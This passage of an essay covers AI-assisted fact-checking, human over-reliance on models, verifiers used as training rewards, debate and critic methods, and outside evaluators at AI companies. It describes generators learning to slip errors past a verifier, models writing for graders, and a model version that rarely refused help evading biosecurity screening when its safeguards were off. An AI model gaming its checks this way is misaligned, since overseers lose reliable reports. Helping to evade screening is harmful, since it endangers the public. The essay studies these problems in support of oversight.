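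Both studies recruited people from Prolific, but Jain and colleagues' raters could return and improve. In their main comparison of kinds of assistance, Jain and colleagues kept each rater in one group. Shi and colleagues also kept each person in one condition within each dataset, but their records don't show that the assignment was random. Some of the difference between their assisted and unaided raters could therefore come from who was in each group.

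*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found only a small gain from combining people with a model. Its 1,886 items covered subjects including facts, long documents and deception. On the test items used for routing, GPT-5 mini scored 68.9 per cent alone and 69.3 per cent when some items were routed to people, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing people the model's two most likely answers on doubtful items helped when the model was right but brought no significant gain when it was wrong.

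*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, is more encouraging. It tested four groups of 12 people, from elementary school pupils to master's students. On the older claims, they scored 58.3 to 73.0 per cent alone and 79.3 to 85.0 per cent with a model, which scored 78 per cent by itself. With web search as well, they scored 81.0 to 87.7 per cent. The groups were small, but the result shows that people using a model can do better than either people or the model alone.

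### Professionals and newsrooms

Most of these raters were members of the public, who may give up their own view more easily than professional fact-checkers, whose job includes arguing with writers. Comparable experiments with professionals are hard to find.

The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with it. They adopted the model's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when it was right and they had been wrong. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time (confidence interval 51 to 78 per cent), giving up a correct answer in about a third of these cases. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that expertise doesn't prevent over-reliance.

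The specialists in the *DeepFact* study became more accurate as they reviewed a verifier's evidence, but they were settling disagreements between the verifier's answer and an existing label, not simply approving an answer.

Some newsrooms are trying out models for routine work. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, Der Spiegel's checking department cannot check every article the magazine publishes each day and has been testing a tool that automates routine checks.

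Other tools find evidence and leave the judgement to a person. DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, helped build SPOT, a tool for working out where a video was filmed. A journalist can type a request for a fountain, a church and a tower block within 60 metres of each other in the City of London, and SPOT marks the matching places on a map. The journalist then compares them with the video. A wrong match wastes some time but is easy to see. Full Fact's claim-finding tools divide the work in a similar way.

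Fact-checkers tend to defend this division. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* describes a study that drew on interviews and on the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. Interviewees treated AI as a supporting tool and insisted that humans remain responsible for what they publish. But that principle doesn't ensure a careful check, because a person who approves every verdict from a model is still formally responsible for those verdicts.

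Measured error rates for these newsroom tools are also hard to find. Surveys show how many organisations use AI, but an editor choosing a tool needs to know how many errors checkers miss with and without it.

### Which claims a person should check

Suppose a report contains 200 claims and a checker has time for 50. Sending the 50 least confident verdicts to the checker would follow Jain and colleagues' method, but would leave every confident error in place. A better plan is to divide the time:

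- The checker first takes the claims that would do most harm if they were wrong, such as accusations, quotations and the main conclusion, however confident the model is.
- Next come claims on which the model's verdicts vary from run to run, and claims it left undecided that a phone call might settle.
- The rest of the time, perhaps enough for 15 claims, goes to a random sample of those the model confidently accepted.

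Fifteen claims are too few to judge one report, but ten reports would provide a sample of 150. If confident errors recur in one type of claim, such as statements about causes, the organisation should send more claims of that type to human checkers.

The organisation should set its confidence threshold using claims that people have already checked, then test it on other checked claims. It should also confirm that its checkers do better than the model on claims below the threshold. If they do worse, sending them those claims will make the report less accurate.

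### What to show, and when

For a simple claim, the evidence favours showing the checker quotations with links to their sources, without the model's verdict or explanation. When a claim summarises a long document, the checker should have the whole document, because a few passages may omit something important.

Quotations can still mislead if the model selects only those that support the claim. A checker who reads only those quotations is in the same position as the checkers who worked from Stephen Glass's notes. The model's instructions should therefore include searching for contrary evidence, and the checker should run at least one independent search when the claim is important.

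The order in which checkers see the evidence and the model's verdict also matters. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants read the claim, then the model's verdict and its certainty, then an explanation. They saw the evidence last, and only if they clicked on it. A checking department could instead have the checker read the claim and the evidence and record a verdict before seeing the model's. If the two verdicts differed, the checker would return to the source before making a final decision.

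Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach, which has some support from research on other kinds of decisions. It takes longer than approving a verdict, but the extra time applies only to claims that a person was going to check anyway.

### How to notice over-reliance

Recording a first and a final verdict also lets the organisation measure over-reliance. As in the study of physicians, it can track how often checkers correct themselves when the model is right and how often they keep a correct verdict when the model is wrong. If the first figure is high and the second is low, checkers are following the model without distinguishing good advice from bad.

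If checkers normally see the model's verdict from the start, the organisation needs an experiment to measure how the verdict affects them. It could collect 100 false claims that the model accepts and show checkers the verdict for a random half. If they catch 30 of the 50 errors without the verdict and 18 of the 50 with it, showing the verdict has lowered their catch rate from 60 to 36 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is about 5 to 43 percentage points, so a test of this size would detect a large effect but could miss a small one.

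A test of whether a model's errors mislead checkers has to use claims that the model gets wrong. On a typical mixture, checkers' gains in accuracy where the model is right can hide their losses where it is wrong, as happened in Shi and colleagues' study. The share of claims that checkers accept is a warning sign that is easier to measure, provided that somebody knows how many are true. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who were given explanations accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers when only about 70 per cent were correct.

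The organisation should repeat the test as its checkers gain experience, because help that suits a beginner can distract someone more skilled. Checkers should also do some work without the model. *Althea* (2026), which describes an AI fact-checking system, cites a study in which conversations with an AI immediately made people better at judging news, but four weeks later their ability to detect false news without help had declined.

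## Using verifiers to train and oversee AI systems

Developers also use a verifier's verdicts to train generators. In a common method, the generator writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a score, called the *reward*. Training then makes the generator more likely to write answers like those that scored high.

If two answers each contain one false claim and the verifier catches only one, the answer with the undetected error gets the higher reward. Over thousands of questions, the generator learns to avoid the errors the verifier catches, but the undetected ones may become more common because they carry no penalty.

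### How undetected errors can increase

Suppose a report contains 20 false claims. Sixteen are wrong names, dates and figures, which the verifier catches 90 per cent of the time. The other four are subtler, such as a finding about some patients stated without the word "some", and the verifier catches only 10 per cent of these. After training against this verifier, the generator rarely gets a name or figure wrong, but it writes more broad statements, where the subtler errors occur.

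| Kind of error | Before: written | Before: caught | Before: passed | After: written | After: caught | After: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and figures | 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Subtler errors | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 20 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 9 | 1.7 | 7.3 |

Even if someone corrects every flagged claim, readers now get 7.3 errors per report, up from 5.2. The verifier's miss rate has risen from 26 to 81 per cent, although nobody has changed the verifier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target. A developer who watches only the flags might think the problem is nearly solved, because the verifier now catches 89 per cent fewer false claims.

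The training reduced the total number of false claims. If the generator had still made only four subtle errors, 3.7 errors would have gone undetected and the training would have been a clear success. At these catch rates, undetected errors increase only if the generator makes more than about 5.7 subtle errors per report.

A random audit could detect the increase, but it would have to be large. If each report has 200 claims and the verifier raises no false alarms, the share of passed claims that are false rises from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a person would need to check more than 6,000 passed claims from before the training and as many from after it. They would usually need to check far fewer if they looked only at the kinds of statement where subtle errors occur.

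Some users think they see the effects of this kind of training. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

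Errors can also become harder to catch simply because the generator is more capable. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge each other's answers without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

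Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, so shared mistakes may explain part of the gap, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A stronger generator may therefore leave about as many undetected errors as a weaker one. Suppose the weaker generator is wrong on 40 of 100 questions and the stronger one on 15. At those rejection rates, the verifier would pass about 13 of the weaker generator's wrong answers (40 × 0.32) and about 12 of the stronger one's (15 × 0.83).

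Verifiers accepted most correct answers, but they were less reliable on hard problems because they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. In 39 per cent of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. A larger verifier didn't always help. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

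These models are now old, and they had to judge the answers by reasoning alone. A fact verifier with a search tool relies less on being able to answer the question itself, so the effect may be smaller for factual claims.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found the same trend with a fixed verifier and generators of different sizes. On school mathematics problems, the verifier, GPT-4o mini, accepted 12 per cent of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 per cent of those from a model with 14 billion. The rise levelled off among the largest generators.

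A better verifier did help a small generator. A 7-billion-parameter model got 39 per cent of the harder problems wrong. GPT-4o mini missed 42 per cent of those errors, while GPT-4.1 missed only about 5 per cent. Rajput and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 also rejected 46 per cent of all answers, and that an expensive model then had to replace each one. But even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39 per cent. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 15 per cent of the correct answers, so most of the replacement cost came from the generator's errors.

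### When the verifier also measures progress

Rajput and colleagues then trained a generator using its verifier's decisions. A small model answered mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Accepted answers went to the user. When GPT-4o mini rejected an answer, a teacher model wrote a replacement, which went to the user and also became a training example.

Throughout training, GPT-4o mini judged about 3 per cent of the delivered answers to be wrong. The real error rate, calculated from the answer key, ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. GPT-4o mini had already accepted most of these answers, so asking it to judge them again could not reveal the errors it had missed.

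The rise to 32 per cent happened because the training damaged the small model, as it did with every teacher the researchers tried. It is therefore not evidence that the generator had learned to get errors past the verifier. The results come from single training runs, but the gap between the verifier's estimate and the real error rate is too large to be an accident of one run.

Even successful training of this kind would leave some errors in place, because the generator gets corrections only for the errors that the verifier rejects. If the generator is wrong on a share *q* of questions at the start, and the verifier misses a share *m* of those errors, Rajput and colleagues predict that

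share of delivered answers that stay wrong ≲ *qm*.

If *q* is 30 per cent and *m* is 40 per cent, the limit is about 12 per cent. The final figure can be lower because learning to avoid one error may also prevent similar ones.

They tested the prediction in a simulation where training did improve the generator. With *qm* at 33 per cent, delivered errors levelled off at 25 per cent, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 5 per cent. When accepted answers also became training examples, errors levelled off at 30 per cent because the generator was learning from its own undetected mistakes.

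Replacing the single verifier with four that had independent weaknesses lowered the figure from 25 per cent to 14. Giving a random 40 per cent of the items a perfect check lowered it only to 22, since the verifier already judged most of those items well. The researchers built the verifier's weaknesses into the simulation, so these figures don't predict what would happen with real models, whose weaknesses are rarely independent.

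### Successful training for factual accuracy

Training with model verifiers has also made generators more accurate, though *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure as well as a success. When the reward came directly from a method like FActScore, which measures the share of supported claims, the model learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. A model can score well on this measure by making a few safe claims.

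The researchers then added detail and relevance to the reward. On six benchmarks, the rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers became 23 per cent more detailed. Automatic verifiers also scored these tests, so human checks would be stronger evidence.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. An answer earned one point if the verifier found no factual errors in it, and zero otherwise. The rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3 per cent, and on short questions the model learned to reply "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a generator can't make up for one error by adding twenty trivial truths, but an answer still gets full credit if the verifier misses its only error.

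### Critics and debate

A verifier can also explain its objections, which lets a person or another model check them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. People inserted mistakes into ChatGPT's code and described each one. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these examples and on people's ratings of critiques.

On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

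A good critic could make a verifier safer to use as a reward. In the example with 20 false claims, suppose the critic's comments raised the catch rate for subtle errors from 10 to 60 per cent. If the generator still made eight subtle errors after training, 3.3 errors in total would pass instead of 7.3. But a critic trained to persuade a judge might also learn to argue convincingly against true claims, so the generator needs to be able to reply.

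*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue for different answers in front of a judge and rewarding the winner. If one model makes a false claim, its opponent can try to expose it. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

Debate worked well in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters had read a story that the judges couldn't see, and software confirmed that their quotations came from it. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

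*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19, somewhat more accurately after hearing two opposing advisers than after hearing one.

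These results suggest that debate is most useful for claims that rest on long documents, where a debater can point to the relevant passage. In the experiment at Google DeepMind, by contrast, raters who saw arguments on both sides did no better than unaided raters. Debate also can't expose an error that both debaters make.

### Judging research proposals

Some AI developers want models to do AI safety research and judge it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul recommends starting with "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure. People can delegate these tasks even to a model they don't trust, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

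Models already do well on some of these tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced these failures significantly.

Judgments of a research proposal are harder to score before anyone has done the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

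At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements they made after discussion and with strong confidence. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in about 77 per cent of the pairs.

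The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. The other models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none was clearly better than chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because there were so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

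The models had some biases. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

These biases would matter if a developer used the verdicts as a reward to train a generator, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons but a consistent bias doesn't. The generator might learn to write proposals that answer the prompt neatly but are no better as research.

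The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which experiments would succeed. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### Proofs that software can check

Some mathematical results don't need a judge's opinion. If a model claims to have found a faster method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT and writes the proof in a language called Lean, software can check every step.

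An argument that merely sounds convincing can't pass this check. People only have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match what they meant. For example, known methods can solve 3-SAT quickly on an imaginary computer that adds, multiplies and divides whole numbers of any length in a single step. If the formal definition of a computer allowed such steps, the software could accept a valid proof that didn't apply to real computers.

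Fact-checkers face the same problem when they work out what a claim says before looking for evidence. In training, a developer can reward a generator for proofs that pass the check with little risk of rewarding false ones, as long as somebody else writes the statement to be proved. A generator that chose its own statement could earn the reward by proving something easier.

Few claims in an ordinary report can be expressed in Lean. Exact checks by ordinary software, such as adding up a column of figures, are also limited, because someone still has to confirm that the software added the right column.

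### Outside evaluators at AI companies

People who oversee AI developers face many of the same problems as magazine fact-checking departments. The failures at magazines suggest that evaluators should have access to working records, gather some evidence independently and have the power to stop a release. They also suggest that anyone who overrules an evaluator's doubts should record the reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

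| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

A language model's working records include the training data, the verifier's instructions and the reward each answer received. An evaluator with these records could see which errors the training had penalised and which it had ignored. METR's access at Anthropic seems better suited to this than access limited to an agreed scope, because an evaluator may not know in advance which records will matter. But the records still come from the company, much as Stephen Glass's notes came from Glass, so evaluators also need to run their own tests.

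SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received early access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With an outer layer of safeguards switched off, one version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

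This went better than at Rolling Stone, where the checker's doubts changed nothing. The fault was also less dangerous than it may sound, because versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout. But once a developer knows which test a model failed, a perfect score on the same test is weaker evidence than before. To find out whether the model had improved beyond that test, an evaluator would need requests the developer hadn't seen.

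Under the terms described here, an evaluator can't stop a release at either company. Most magazine checkers can't stop publication either, but a publisher can overrule an editor who ignores a checker, and the subject of an article can sue. An AI company that overrules an evaluator mainly risks criticism, so the evaluator's right to publish its findings matters a great deal.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its terms. A promise not to veto reports addresses part of the objection, but it doesn't give METR any authority over a release.

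METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first report under the new arrangement and the first test of the right to publish. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but "narrow" redactions can still cover most of what a reader would need to check the conclusions.

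METR was at least able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The table shows readers where they have to take somebody's word, as green dots did for Time's editors in 1927.
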